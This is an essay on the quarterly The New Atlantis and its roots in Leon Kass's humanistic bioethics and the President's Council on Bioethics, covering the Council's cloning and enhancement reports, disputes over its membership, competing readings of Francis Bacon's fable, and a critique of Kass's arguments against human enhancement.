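# The New Atlantis and its intellectual lineage: Leon Kass, Francis Bacon and the President's Council on Bioethics

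## How did The New Atlantis grow out of Leon Kass's bioethics and the President's Council?

*The New Atlantis* is an American quarterly about science, technology and society. The Ethics and Public Policy Center, a conservative think tank in Washington, D.C., founded it in the spring of 2003 and named it after a fable by Francis Bacon, the English philosopher of science. Its early editors and writers belonged to the circle of Leon Kass, a physician and teacher who was then chairing the President's Council on Bioethics. President George W. Bush had created the Council, an advisory body, in 2001, and it lasted until 2009. Some of the journal's editors and writers also worked for the Council. The group shared Kass's approach to questions about new technology and applied it mostly to cloning, embryo research and drugs, but also, from the first issue, to artificial intelligence.

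### Kass and humanistic bioethics

Kass studied biology and medicine at the University of Chicago, took a doctorate in biochemistry at Harvard and did research at the National Institutes of Health. He then turned to teaching classic texts, at St. John's College in Annapolis and later at Chicago's Committee on Social Thought. Carl Mitcham (2006), in *In Qualified Praise of the Leon Kass Council On Bioethics*, attributes this change partly to the influence of Leo Strauss, a political philosopher who defended the ancient Greeks and the Bible against the modern project of conquering nature through science. But Kass told Discover, in *A Chat With George W. Bush's Conscience*, that he does not come from a school of thought. He did credit his friend Hans Jonas, a philosopher of biology, telling a reporter in 2001 that Jonas was the first person to show him how to philosophize about life while attending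 to modern science. The law professor R. Alta Charo, a critic of Kass, records the remark in the notes to *Passing on the Right* (2004).

Bioethics became an academic field in the 1970s, and its practitioners mostly asked whether a treatment benefits the patient, whether the patient chose it freely, and whether people have fair access to it. Kass thought these questions were legitimate but too few. In his approach, which may be called humanistic bioethics, he also asked how a technology affects human character and purposes, and he drew on literature, philosophy and religion as well as technical papers.

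Cloning shows the difference in practice. In 1997 the National Bioethics Advisory Commission, which advised President Clinton, concluded that cloning a child would be unethical for the time being because it was unsafe. That objection would no longer hold once the technique became safe. Kass's Council agreed about the danger, but argued that the experiments needed to make cloning safe would themselves violate the ethics of research on human beings. Even if cloning worked, the Council argued, parents would be selecting a child's whole genetic makeup in advance and might come to see the child as a product made to order. The child would also grow up in the shadow of a person who had already lived, and a son cloned from his father would be his father's genetic twin.

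There is also a political claim behind this. Gilbert Meilaender, a Christian ethicist who sat on the Council throughout, sets it out in *On Bioethics in Public* (2010), drawing on John H. Evans. Evans argued that national bioethics commissions from the mid-1970s onward largely took the goals of research for granted and debated the means. He held that they did so deliberately, which kept oversight of science with appointed experts rather than elected legislatures. On that reading, bringing back questions about goals was also a way of returning those questions to the public.

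### The Bioethics Council at work

Bush announced the Council at the end of a televised speech on 9 August 2001, most of which concerned federal money for embryonic stem cell research. He created it by executive order on 28 November, giving it the task of "fundamental inquiry into the human and moral significance" of developments in biology and medicine, and did not require its members to agree. The eighteen members, who first met in January 2002, were scientists, physicians, lawyers, philosophers, theologians and social scientists, plus one newspaper columnist. Few had made their names as bioethicists, as Kass intended. He told the first meeting that it was "a council on bioethics, not a council of bioethicists." He also gave a whole session of that meeting to "The Birth-Mark", Nathaniel Hawthorne's story of a scientist who kills his wife while trying to remove a blemish from her face.

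Meilaender counts thirty-six Council meetings, under Kass until 2005 and then under Edmund Pellegrino, a physician and ethicist at Georgetown University. Nine of the original eighteen members stayed throughout. The Council published its first report, *Human Cloning and Human Dignity*, in July 2002. *Beyond Therapy*, on enhancement (the use of biomedical technology to improve healthy people), followed in October 2003. Over the next six months the Council published an anthology of readings, a review of stem cell research and *Reproduction and Responsibility* (2004), on the regulation of fertility medicine and embryo research. Later reports dealt with ways of obtaining stem cells without destroying embryos, care of the old and the definition of death. Several reports made no policy recommendations, but in his letter to the president, Kass described those in *Reproduction and Responsibility*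 as unanimous.

The President's Council on Bioethics' cloning report, *Human Cloning and Human Dignity* (2002), best shows how the members handled disagreement, and later summaries have tended to oversimplify what they decided. The report replaced the usual terms "reproductive" and "therapeutic" cloning with "cloning-to-produce-children" and "cloning-for-biomedical-research." Both start with making a cloned embryo. The first is meant to bring the embryo to birth, while in the second researchers take it apart for study or for its stem cells. The Council unanimously called cloning-to-produce-children unethical and asked for an indefinite federal ban that would bind everyone, whether or not they took federal money.

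The members split ten to seven on cloning for research. The ten, including Kass and Meilaender, recommended a four-year moratorium, again covering privately funded work. The seven recommended allowing the research under strict federal regulation: Elizabeth Blackburn, Daniel Foster, Michael Gazzaniga, William May, Janet Rowley, Michael Sandel and James Q. Wilson. The eighteenth listed member, the Yale law professor Stephen L. Carter, appears in neither group. *President's Council Rejects Complete Cloning Ban* (PBS NewsHour, 2002) reported that one member took no position, but Meilaender later wrote that one of the original eighteen had resigned before the report came out.

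The ten also disagreed among themselves. Some thought the research wrong in any circumstances and wanted time to persuade the country. Others would have accepted it under regulation, but thought scientists would have little reason to help build a regulatory system if they could start work at once. Meilaender puts three of the ten in this second group. If those three are counted with the seven, most of the members who took a position did not want a permanent ban, so each side could claim some support from the vote.

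Each side wrote its own moral case, in the first person, for the body of the report, and fourteen members added personal statements at the end. The supporters of research also recorded a split among themselves. Most granted the early embryo some special respect and would have stopped all work on it after fourteen days of development, while a few thought it deserved no more respect than other human cells. The report presented the disagreement unusually thoroughly, but the procedure behind it drew complaints. Charo cites a *Science* article reporting that the moratorium became the majority position only after two members changed their publicly stated views following the June meeting, and that many of their colleagues learned of the shift from the draft of the final report. Blackburn told the magazine that the option "got thrown in at the last minute."

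### The journal

*The New Atlantis* appeared the following spring. The Ethics and Public Policy Center's *The New Atlantis Journal Launches* (2003), dated 20 May, most prominently featured Kass's essay "Ageless Bodies, Happy Souls", which he had first delivered in a lecture series at the Center. The editorial staff were all in their twenties, and the National Catholic Register, in *New Generation in Bioethics Launches Magazine*, called them the "Kass generation". Yuval Levin, whom the newspaper identified as both a Council staffer and an editor of the journal, said he hoped to supply conservatives with ideas on science. Ronald Bailey, a libertarian science writer who favoured human cloning, also welcomed the journal. He found the opening editorial too gloomy but praised the editors for taking the subject seriously.

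That editorial, Eric Cohen's *The New Politics of Technology* (2003), extended Kass's complaint about bioethics to technology in general. Cohen wrote that bioethics had narrowed itself to personal choice and the fair distribution of medical resources, and had neglected human nature and the moral and religious views of ordinary citizens. The journal would try to broaden the field. It would give special attention to biotechnology, alongside weapons, surveillance, space travel and the media, and Cohen asked in passing how artificial intelligence would change our idea of what is uniquely human. The editorial is less hostile to technology than Kass's reputation might suggest. Writing a year and a half after the September 11 attacks, Cohen argued that human evil often makes new technology a moral necessity, and he answered the question of whether modern life is worth preserving with a "resounding,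 if sober, yes." He also distinguished technical problems, which engineers can fix, from the question of which powers a society ought to want, on which engineers have no special authority.

Cohen edited the journal until February 2007. Adam Keiper, a cofounder and its first managing editor, succeeded him and stayed for a decade. *A Note to Our Readers* (2017) announced the next editor, Ari N. Schulman, who had been assistant editor by the winter of 2009–2010. (Adam Schulman, who worked on the staff of the Bioethics Council, is a different man.) The publisher changed more gradually. In 2010 the Ethics and Public Policy Center formed a joint venture with the Center for the Study of Technology and Society, which became sole owner and publisher on 1 January 2018, according to the Ethics and Public Policy Center's *The New Atlantis Becomes Independent* (2018).

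### Who belonged to both

The Council had members, whom the president appointed and who voted, and staff, who did research and drafting. The journal similarly has editors and contributors who only write for it. The roles of the six people who link the two institutions most closely are listed below.

| Person | At the Bioethics Council | At *The New Atlantis* |
|---|---|---|
| Eric Cohen | Staff: senior research consultant by July 2002 | Editor from the founding to February 2007, then editor-at-large |
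| Yuval Levin | Staff: senior research analyst by July 2002, later executive director, until 2005 | Senior editor from 2003, with a period of leave |
| O. Carter Snead | Staff: general counsel, 2003–2005 | Contributor, from Spring 2004 |
| Gilbert Meilaender | Member, January 2002 to June 2009 | Contributor, from the first issue |
| Peter Lawler | Member from 2004 | Contributor, from the first issue |
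| Diana Schaub | Member from 2004 | Contributor from Winter 2004; contributing editor by Spring 2008 |

Levin's work for the Council explains at most part of his absence from The New Atlantis. The Spring 2005 masthead lists him as "on leave", which looks like an effort to keep the two jobs apart, but he had been a senior editor while working for the Council in 2003. The mastheads also still listed him as absent after he left the Council. By then he had joined the White House domestic policy staff, as Bioethics Today reported in *Nope, the President's Bioethics Council Isn't Lobbying for Policy At All*. He was back at The New Atlantis by the summer of 2007.

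Snead wrote less for the journal than the others, but *US member of IBC* (2008), a biographical notice, names him as the principal drafter of the Council's report *Reproduction and Responsibility*. Adam Wolfson reviewed the report for The New Atlantis in the issue that carried Snead's first essay. Wolfson thought the report was perhaps the Council's most important so far, and disclosed that he had been a consultant to the Council in its first year.

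The Winter 2004 issue came even closer to the Council's work, with a group of essays on "better children", "superior performance", "ageless bodies" and "happy souls". These are the subjects of the four central chapters of *Beyond Therapy*, in the same order. Schaub and Lawler wrote two of the essays. The journal was a companion to the Council, with many of the same people and questions, but it was not an official publication. A private think tank published it, and Levin stated in his first essay, "The Paradox of Conservative Bioethics", that he was writing under his own name. Charo was unimpressed by the disclaimer and saw the essay's approach in the Council's official reports as well.

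### The charge that the Council was stacked

Critics said from the first day that Bush and Kass had filled the Council with people who agreed with them. Arthur Caplan, a bioethicist at the University of Pennsylvania, called it "a council of clones". Kass found this criticism somewhat hypocritical, as earlier commissions had left out the right-to-life movement. Charo answers that those commissions had not neglected religion, since Clinton's included a professor of religious studies and regularly heard from religious leaders.

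The cloning vote counts against the simple form of the charge, since a president who wanted a rubber stamp would hardly have appointed seven people prepared to vote for research cloning. The membership changes of 2004 are harder to explain away. On 27 February the White House ended the terms of two of the seven, the molecular biologist Blackburn and the theologian and ethicist May. The president then appointed Schaub, Lawler and the neurosurgeon Benjamin Carson.

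Kass replied within days, in the Washington Post's *We Don't Play Politics with Science* (2004). He called the accusations "malicious and false" and pointed to the reports, which gave arguments on both sides of research cloning and an agreed account of the state of stem cell science. His defence of the new appointments was weaker. He wrote that the newcomers' views on the matters before the Council were completely unknown, which Bailey rebutted the same day in Reason's *Leon Kass Learns to Spin* (2004). Schaub had described cloning for research as "slavery plus abortion" at an event in October 2002, on a panel where Kass also spoke, and Lawler had reviewed *Beyond Therapy* in print. Kass also said that May had wanted to leave, but May told the *Baltimore Sun* that it had not been his choice.

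Blackburn and her fellow biologist Rowley objected instead to how the reports were edited. In *Reason as Our Guide* (2004) they wrote that they had accepted their seats knowing they would be in the minority, on assurances that the Council would hear their views and work them into its statements. The Council then did not make the changes they requested to *Beyond Therapy*. One chapter quoted a researcher who said that the real aim of work on ageing was to keep people alive forever, and the Council declined their request to quote more representative scientists as well. The same chapter stressed a link between long life and low fertility, although they had supplied literature showing that no mechanism necessarily connects the two. They also thought that the stem cell report understated how much better scientists understood embryonic cells than most adult ones. Readers can check these objections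 against the text. Kass's general answer, that the reports treat opposing moral views fairly, does not address them, because a report can be fair to every moral position and still give a slanted picture of the science.

Opinion outside the Council did not split strictly along party lines. *Lament for a Bioethics Council* (First Things, 2009) quotes the bioethicist Carl Elliott, who disliked the Bush administration, praising *Beyond Therapy* as "ideologically balanced". In "The New Conservatives in Bioethics", Ruth Macklin, a philosopher and a leading figure in mainstream bioethics, faulted Kass's allies for offering poetic and metaphorical language instead of evidence and argument. One of her examples came from the first issue of *The New Atlantis*, where Meilaender had used a poem to explain what it means to call a child a gift. She thought such language was religious and likely to stop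 a conversation among people of different beliefs. Meilaender replied that calling a child a gift does not prove anything but gives people something to examine and dispute, and that secular terms such as "autonomy" also rest on metaphysical assumptions. He is right that a metaphor can open a discussion, but Macklin's objection still holds when an argument depends on the metaphor to establish its conclusion.

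### Closure and the Witherspoon Council

The Council's mandate was due to run until 30 September 2009, but on 10 June its members received letters from the Obama White House saying their service would end the next day. A press officer told the *New York Times* that the Council had been "a philosophically leaning advisory group" and that the new president wanted practical policy options. The description was fair to *Beyond Therapy* but less fair to the reports on cloning and reproduction, which had made definite proposals.

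Obama's commission, under the political theorist Amy Gutmann, had its full membership by April 2010. In *Nothing to See Here* (First Things, 2010), Cohen and Levin predicted that the commission's narrow brief would turn every question of whether to do something into a question of how to do it. They announced a "shadow commission" at the Witherspoon Institute, a conservative research centre in Princeton. This became the Witherspoon Council on Ethics and the Integrity of Science, and *The New Atlantis* published its reports. *Members of the Witherspoon Council* (The New Atlantis, 2015) lists fourteen people. Many had served Bush's Council, including Meilaender, Schaub, Robert P. George and William Hurlbut as members, and Cohen, Levin and Snead on the staff. The list also includes Charles Rubin, who wrote the essay on artificial intelligence in the journal's first issue.

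## What does the journal's title take from Francis Bacon?

The journal takes its name from a short work of fiction that Bacon wrote in about 1623 and never finished. William Rawley, his chaplain, published it in 1627, the year after Bacon died. The story describes an island with a powerful and secretive research college, and readers still disagree about whether Bacon wanted anyone to copy it. The journal's writers have given several answers.

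### The island and its college

Bacon's *New Atlantis* begins with a ship that leaves Peru for China and Japan, gets lost in the Pacific and runs out of food. The fifty-one people aboard, seventeen of them sick, pray for land and reach an unknown island called Bensalem. People on the shore wave them off with sticks, but an official soon brings a scroll, written in four languages and marked with a cross, that offers food, medicine and repairs. After the sailors swear they are not pirates, the islanders house them, confine them for three days and treat their sick, who recover quickly. The officials refuse tips because they already have salaries and do not want to be "twice paid."

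The governor of the guest house, a Christian priest, tells the visitors the island's history. About nineteen hundred years earlier, a king named Solamona decided that his country was so well off that almost any change would make it worse. He kept out most foreigners, stopped his own people from travelling and founded a college, Salomon's House, to study "the works and creatures of God." Every twelve years the college secretly sends fellows abroad to collect books and inventions. The island became Christian after a pillar of light appeared at sea. A fellow of the college, whose order could supposedly tell miracles from natural effects and illusions, declared it a miracle. The light then broke up and left a floating chest, which held the whole Bible, including some books that nobody had yet written.

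At the end of the tale, one of the Fathers of Salomon's House tells the narrator in private that the college exists to know the causes of things and to extend "human empire, to the effecting of all things possible." He then lists its powers, many of them over living bodies, without distinguishing cures from enhancements. The fellows cure diseases in chambers of specially prepared air and make a "Water of Paradise" for health and long life. Some of their foods let people fast for long periods, and others toughen the flesh and greatly increase strength. They make animals larger or smaller than their kind, fertile or barren, and cross species to produce new ones that can breed. They generate worms, flies and fish from rotting matter, and know beforehand which creature will result. They also test poisons and medicines on animals and keep some alive after removing organs that Europeans consider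 vital, to learn "what may be wrought upon the body of man."

The fellows also meet to decide which of their inventions to publish, and swear an oath to conceal the others. The Father says of these secrets that "some of those we do reveal sometimes to the state and some not." Kass's circle wanted citizens and legislators to judge which powers a society should use. In Bensalem the scientists make that judgment, and the government may not know that some of the inventions exist. The college does, however, punish fellows with disgrace and a fine if they present a natural effect as a marvel, and the fellows pray every day that God will turn their work to "good and holy uses." The Father gives the narrator permission to publish what he has heard for the good of other nations. The text then breaks off, with a note that "the rest was not perfected."

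### The relief of man's estate

The phrase from Bacon that the journal's writers quote most often comes from *The Advancement of Learning* (1605), a much earlier work than the tale. In it, he complains that people pursue learning for the wrong reasons, such as to settle a restless mind, win arguments or make money. He wrote that knowledge should be a storehouse for "the glory of the Creator and the relief of man's estate." "Estate" here means condition, so relieving it means making human life less hard. Liberty Fund (2023), an American educational foundation, describes the two purposes as nearly synonymous for Bacon. He pairs them again in the tale, where Solamona founds his college so that God will have more glory from his works and people more benefit from using them.

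Later writers have often dropped the first purpose. In "Human Frailty and Human Dignity", an essay in The New Atlantis from the winter of 2004–2005, Kass gave "the Baconian motto" as "the conquest of nature for the relief of man's estate." This leaves out the Creator and adds a conquest that Bacon's sentence does not mention. The addition is not unfair, since Bacon also wrote about enlarging human empire, but the shortened motto sounds more worldly than the original.

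### Why the editors took the name

The editors explain the title in a statement on the second page of every issue of The New Atlantis. They write that Bacon wanted to show how technology could improve human life and to foresee the moral and political difficulties it would bring. They admit that his book has no obvious answers and that "perhaps it seduces more than it warns." They add that "to a great extent, we live in the world Bacon imagined," and that the task is therefore to live well with "both its burdens and its blessings."

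When the journal was launched, Eric Cohen told the National Catholic Register that Bacon's fable was "the creation story of modern life and modern science." He wanted to celebrate the parts of medicine that serve human dignity and set limits on the parts that risk turning human life into a thing. The journal's printed statement is generous to Bacon, which may surprise a reader who expects the title to be ironic. The editors credit him with seeing the dangers, though many of the essays they later published do not.

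### The case against Bacon

The usual criticism pairs Bacon with the French philosopher René Descartes. A review in Humanitas summarises Kass's version, which draws on Leo Strauss and Hans Jonas. On this account, ancient science tried to discover what things are, while Bacon and Descartes wanted science to serve human needs and so asked how things work and how to manipulate them. People came to see nature as material to use rather than as a source of purposes. Because human beings are part of nature, the same methods can be used on them, and nobody can then appeal to human nature as a reason to stop. Charles Rubin extends the line from Bacon to people who welcome the replacement of human beings by machines.

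Merrill (2008), in *Masters and Possessors of Nature*, attributes the idea of conquering nature to Bacon, and says Descartes supplied the mathematical physics and saw that medicine would be the most important instrument. Kass criticizes this project most directly in *L'Chaim and Its Limits* (First Things, 2001), an essay against the pursuit of immortality. He writes that "victory over mortality is the unstated but implicit goal of modern medical science," and of the whole scientific project to which Bacon and Descartes called mankind. By his account, they founded a science meant to reverse the curse on Adam and Eve and recover the tree of life, and as medicine succeeded, people came to regard every death as premature and to think that anything is permitted if it saves a life.

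Bacon's tale supports much of this. The Father sets no limit on what the college may try to do, and he mentions both longer life, several times, and animal experiments carried out with human bodies in mind. It is harder to show that two seventeenth-century writers are responsible for how patients and doctors now think about death. People have always feared death, and better medicine would probably have raised their expectations regardless of what Bacon wrote.

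Yuval Levin's version, in *The Moral Challenge of Modern Science* (The New Atlantis, 2006), avoids some of this difficulty because it does not depend on a hidden goal. Levin treats Bacon and Descartes as moral reformers who openly wanted to relieve suffering, and he grants that modern societies tolerate far less misery than earlier ones. He also accepts Bacon's reply to the worry about misuse, that people can misuse courage and strength as well. His concern is that a society that agrees with Descartes that health is "the primary good" will tend to sacrifice other things it values, such as equality or self-government, whenever they conflict with health. His main example is embryo research. Kass, however, points out in "Human Frailty and Human Dignity" that Americans do accept moral limits on medicine, including limits on human experiments and a rule against paying for organs. Levin thinks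 most such limits survive because they protect health and safety, but that does not obviously explain the rule about organs, since a market might save lives.

Other critics have concentrated on the island's politics. Robert Faulkner, a scholar of Bacon, concluded that Bensalem's peace depends on an opaque and frightening political machine in which Salomon's House holds religious, scientific and political power. Jerry Weinberger, a political philosopher, called its people "contented cows" and suspected that the island's conversion was a fraud. The Father tells the narrator that his colleagues can project light over great distances and could easily deceive the senses. A member of their own order also certified the pillar of light as a miracle. Cabinet (2017), an arts magazine, notes that scientists have long treated Salomon's House as a manifesto even though one of its buildings is devoted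 to illusions. The secrecy passage is good evidence for Faulkner's reading. The fraud is only a possibility, because Bacon shows that the fellows had the means to commit it but never shows them doing so.

### Bacon as a religious reformer

Stephen McKnight, a historian at the University of Florida, rejected most of this in "Francis Bacon's God", which The New Atlantis published in the fall of 2005. Weinberger and an earlier political theorist, Howard White, had both held that Bacon used Christian language to disguise a secular programme. McKnight thinks Bacon used that language sincerely. McKnight's key term is "instauration", Bacon's word for his whole project. The Latin Bible uses the related verb for rebuilding the Temple in Jerusalem, which Solomon had first built. McKnight reads Salomon's House as the counterpart of Solomon's Temple, with true religion restoring people's relation to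 God and a reformed science restoring their proper power over nature.

McKnight has plenty of religious material to use in the tale. The sailors' first question is how the island became Christian, the governor is a priest, and the fellows pray daily. McKnight also quotes a passage from Bacon's *New Organon* that bears on Kass's charge. Bacon wrote that human beings lost both their innocence and their dominion over creation at the Fall, and that both losses can be repaired "in some part" in this life, the first by religion and the second by the arts and sciences. So Kass was right that Bacon had the story of Adam in mind, but Bacon promised only a partial repair and did not expect science to make anyone good.

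McKnight is less convincing on the secrecy. He argues that people since the Fall have been selfish and materialistic, and that only the fellows have the spiritual discipline to handle dangerous knowledge. The Father does not give this reason for keeping secrets from the state. If original sin affects everyone, it presumably affects scientists too, and the college's fines for fakery suggest that its members can be tempted. Levin's complaint would also stand even if the piety were sincere, because it is about what happens to a society that puts health first, whatever its founders believed.

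### A society of angels

Louise Liebeskind, an assistant editor of The New Atlantis who wrote her dissertation on Bacon, proposed another reading in the journal in 2023. "If Scientists Were Angels" argues that Bacon never meant Bensalem as a goal or a forecast. The story takes place in his own time, when England had religious division and political intrigue. Bensalem, by contrast, is an island that has had peace for nearly two thousand years, a private revelation from God and a people who are chaste, obedient and indifferent to money. Liebeskind concludes that it is an image of things that "are not and can never be."

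She thinks Bacon hints that the islanders are not quite human. The sailors say they have come to "a land of angels." The first scroll is stamped with cherubim's wings, the people greet visitors by spreading their arms, and a golden cherub tops the Father's chariot. In the Bible, cherubim guard the boundary between human and divine things, including the way back to the tree of life. Her title alludes to James Madison's remark that if men were angels, no government would be necessary. A society with all of Bensalem's advantages might safely set up an institution to do everything possible, but any other society "would be wise to hesitate."

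Liebeskind and McKnight also disagree about Bacon's title, which is strange because Bensalem is not Atlantis. In the tale, Atlantis is America, an old empire that a flood destroyed. McKnight suggests that Bacon was thinking of Plato's version, in which the gods punish Atlantis but leave it a chance to recover, so that a chastened England might become the new Atlantis. Liebeskind points out that Bacon elsewhere listed Plato's Atlantis among the supposed prophecies that people ought to "despise" as far as belief goes. She takes the title as a signal that the story is false and that readers should not treat it as a prophecy. Her explanation is better supported because it rests on Bacon's own comments about the myth, while McKnight offers his as a guess.

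The cherubim appear too often to be accidental, but the islanders do not behave much like angels. Before the feast that honours a man with thirty living descendants, the family settles its quarrels and lawsuits and reproves any member who has fallen into vice. The law cuts the inheritance of children whose parents married without their own parents' consent. Bensalem also has governors, punishments and a navy. Rawley's preface to Bacon's tale is also difficult to reconcile with Liebeskind's reading. He called Salomon's House "a model or description of a college" and thought most of it was within human power, although he admitted that it was too "vast and high" to copy completely. Rawley worked for Bacon and knew him, though he may have misunderstood him. Liebeskind's general point can still hold, because a country can be much better placed than England was to handle such powers even if its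 people are not angels.

### Schulman's answer

Ari Schulman, the journal's editor, responded in the same issue of The New Atlantis (2023), in a twentieth-anniversary essay called "Who Is The New Atlantis For?" He acknowledged that Liebeskind's reading might seem to undercut the journal, which had relied heavily on the case against Bacon. But he still shares the worry behind that case, that people who seek mastery over nature may lose their humanity. He also still thinks that modern science brought a real change, since the move from the astrolabe to the satellite is more than a matter of degree.

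Schulman gave up the idea that things had once been right. In the story he caricatures, the ancients understood science properly until "several authors made mistakes in several important books." People who believe this tend to think science could easily be cured by recovering its sense of purpose or returning to virtuous hands. Schulman would welcome many of these changes but does not expect them to be enough. He objects that the usual criticism still assumes an innocent kind of science that only needs rescuing from the people who corrupted it. He adds that the journal has never finally decided whether Bacon was guilty, and that it has been more consistently suspicious of utopias, including those of technology's critics.

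Schulman connects this to the journal's readers, whom he divides into "builders", who think first of what technology may bring, and "conservers", who think first of what it may destroy. Professors in Great Books programmes read the journal, and so do programmers who find it through Hacker News, an online forum. The journal has published both warnings about mastering nature and arguments for sending people to Mars. Schulman believes that builders and conservers each see something real, and that people who attend to only one side eventually have to face the other. He gives the example of liberal cities that went from scepticism about vaccines to pioneering vaccine passports. This idea is looser than the old case against Bacon, and it offers no way to decide which technologies to refuse.

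Schulman's suspicion that no age ever had an innocent relation to technology also makes Kass's position harder to defend in one respect. In "Human Frailty and Human Dignity", Kass contrasts modern medical science with an older medicine that only helped the body heal and accepted that patients would die. If Schulman is right, the older medicine cannot serve as the standard just because it came first, and a critic of a new drug or procedure has to say what it would damage in the people who use it.

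## What is Kass's argument against human enhancement, and how well does it stand up?

In *Ageless Bodies, Happy Souls*, an essay in the first issue of The New Atlantis (2003), Kass tried to say what enhancement would damage. He asked what could be wrong with a safe drug or genetic change that healthy adults freely choose for themselves. He objected to the wish to master human nature, to means that change people without their understanding or effort, and to the goals of an ageless body and an untroubled soul. *Beyond Therapy* (2003), a report by the President's Council on Bioethics, makes much the same case.

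Kass's argument gives little reason to stop a healthy law student from taking a pill to improve her memory, although it gives better reasons against some other drugs.

### How far the two texts agree

Both texts grew out of *Beyond Therapy*, a paper by Kass that the Council discussed in January 2003 and that has the same main title as the later report. Kass (2003) called his argument in the paper "very much a first attempt." In its endnotes, the Council credits this paper for the discussion of ageless bodies and happy souls, and a paper by the political philosopher Michael Sandel for the discussion of hubris.

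The report by the President's Council on Bioethics is weak evidence that other people reached Kass's conclusions independently. Many sentences in its last chapter are Kass's own, though the Council often softened them. Kass wrote that the pursuit of an ageless body "is finally a distraction and a deformation", while the Council wrote that it "may prove finally to be" one. The Council also added a section on personal identity and considered two more goals, better children and superior performance, which it thought reasonable and sometimes attainable. In the introduction, the Council said that not every member shared every concern and that it mainly wanted to raise questions, not to propose laws.

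### The line between therapy and enhancement

Most earlier writers had assumed that treating disease is always acceptable and that improving healthy people is suspect. Kass thought this distinction was useful shorthand but a poor moral test. "Enhancement" might mean more of something or a better version of it, so both strengthening memory and selectively erasing memories could qualify. "Normal" is also hard to define. If doctors give growth hormone to short people until they reach the average height, the people who used to be average become short and can ask for it too.

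The distinction can also give the wrong answer. A drug taken only to satisfy a desire may be harmless, and helping women bear children after menopause may be unwise even though it restores a natural function. Kass's deepest reason is that healthy people are frail too. Their memories fade and their bodies wear out, so health will not satisfy people who want to escape such limits. If the law student were seventy and forgetting names, a doctor might call her pill a treatment, although some forgetting is normal at that age, and she could not use either label to decide whether to take it.

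Charles Krauthammer, a newspaper columnist on the Council, thought Kass was giving up too much by setting aside the distinction between correcting a defect and improving a normal ability. Without it, he said, "you have kind of disarmed yourself intellectually" (President's Council on Bioethics, *Session 3* transcript, 2003). He gave the example of a surgeon. Steadying a shaky hand seems fine because it corrects a defect, while a drug that makes a good surgeon better is closer to what Kass deplored.

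Kass is right that the line between therapy and enhancement is too blurred to decide cases by itself. But Krauthammer's warning was fair, because Kass later relies on that line to explain why ordinary medicine is not an attempt to master nature. He says such medicine restores a patient's "natural wholeness", which is another way of describing therapy.

### Safety, fairness and freedom

Kass took the usual objections about safety, fairness and access seriously, but thought none of them was the most important. A drug powerful enough to improve one part of the body can probably harm another, but informed people may accept a risk for something they value. Stimulants can give some students an unfair advantage in an exam. Expensive enhancements could also widen the gap between rich and poor, though the Council added that poorer people often benefit once a technology becomes cheap, as they did with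 refrigerators and antibiotics. Kass himself answered that sharing a bad thing equally does not make it good, and compared the complaint about access to that of a diner who says the food is contaminated and the portions are too small.

Kass thought the objection about freedom came closer. If most children take drugs to improve their memories, parents who refuse may seem neglectful. People may also choose the same fashionable improvements and become more alike.

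Even if the law student's pill were safe and cheap and nobody pressed her to take it, Kass would still question its use, because much of life is not a competition. He writes that it would matter to him if a woman loved him only because she had taken a drug that imitates falling in love. The example shows that an enhancement can be safe, fair and voluntary and still spoil something, but not that the student's pill does.

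Francis Fukuyama, a political scientist on the Council, considered the social effects more threatening than the individual ones. Height helps people mainly by comparison, so if all parents bought growth hormone for their children, nobody would gain. Longer lives might benefit each person but slow social change, which often has to wait for an older generation to leave. Kass told the same meeting that he had "blundered" by arguing mostly about individual choices. Fukuyama's point about height applies only partly to memory. If the whole class takes the pill, the student's rank stays the same, but they all know more law, which benefits their future clients.

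### The wisdom of repugnance

Kass then had to explain the remaining unease. He supposed that most people would be repelled by drugs that erase memories, or by a computer link that could download the *Oxford English Dictionary* into the brain, and asked, "is there wisdom in this repugnance?"

The phrase comes from his essay on cloning, which *The New Republic* published in June 1997, a few months after scientists announced the birth of Dolly, a sheep cloned from an adult cell. In *The Wisdom of Repugnance*, a later version for a law review, Kass (1998) observed that people of every kind called human cloning "grotesque" or "revolting" and often could not say why. In a passage quoted by Econlib (2009), an economics website, he called repugnance "the emotional expression of deep wisdom, beyond reason's power fully to articulate it." He asked whether anyone could fully justify their horror at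 father-daughter incest (even with consent), sex with animals, cannibalism, rape or murder, and whether failing to do so would make that horror suspect.

Kass limited this claim in the same essay. Commonweal, a Catholic magazine, quotes his admission that repugnance is "not an argument" and notes that he credited it with wisdom only "in crucial cases." He also granted that people now calmly accept some things that used to repel them. On this reading, revulsion is a warning that something is wrong, and someone still has to find out what.

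Martha Nussbaum (2004), in *Hiding from humanity*, a philosophical study of disgust and shame in the law, named Kass among those who would trust disgust as a guide. Her main objection, which she explained in Reason's interview *Discussing Disgust*, is that a person who finds gay men disgusting has no reasons comparable to those of a parent angry over a child's murder, which a stranger can come to share. The Diversity Reading List's *Hiding from Humanity* entry reports that she also links disgust to an unrealistic wish to be invulnerable, which is awkward for Kass because he accuses the enhancers of much the same wish. A reviewer, in Metapsychology's *Hiding from Humanity*, doubted her psychology and suggested that disgust may be a way of acknowledging our animal side, but her contrast with anger does not depend on that point.

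Kass answers the charge that disgust changes with fashion by quoting Dostoevsky's Raskolnikov, who says that man gets used to everything. He suggests that people can lose a sound moral sense through habit. That does happen, but we would need a reason other than the disgust itself to tell whether a fading disgust was sound or a prejudice. Rape and murder are also poor examples for his case, because people can explain well what is wrong with them.

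So repugnance is a good reason to examine a practice, but it can't settle whether the practice is wrong. The Council seems to have agreed, because it asked whether the disquiet could "withstand rational, anthropological, or ethical scrutiny" instead of asking Kass's question about wisdom. Repugnance is also little help in judging the case of the law student, whose pill would probably disgust hardly anyone.

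### The attitude of mastery

Kass's own first objection is that people who speak of mastering nature know how to change it but not which changes would be good, so they follow whatever impulse they happen to have. Borrowing from the Christian writer C. S. Lewis, he concludes that nature is then really the master. The law student may want a better memory because exams reward it, without asking whether remembering more would make her life better. Unexamined ambition is a real fault, but it doesn't depend on drugs, since she may have chosen law school just as thoughtlessly.

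Sandel had put the objection differently, arguing that enhancement reflects a failure to appreciate that life is a gift. Kass agreed with much of this but pointed out that nature's gifts include smallpox and Alzheimer's disease, so people cannot decide by gratitude alone which gifts to keep. Sandel accepted the point at the January meeting and said that each case needed its own moral inquiry. He thought, for example, that parents who screen embryos for terrible diseases serve an important human purpose, but he doubted that parents who choose a child's sex do.

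Kass wanted a more general guide. He argued that what is given deserves protection only if something in human nature is good, and he suggested as examples procreation, the cycle of life, love and longing, and the ways people teach and learn. He wrote that turning a man into a cockroach would be dehumanizing, and that trying to turn him into more than a man "might be so as well."

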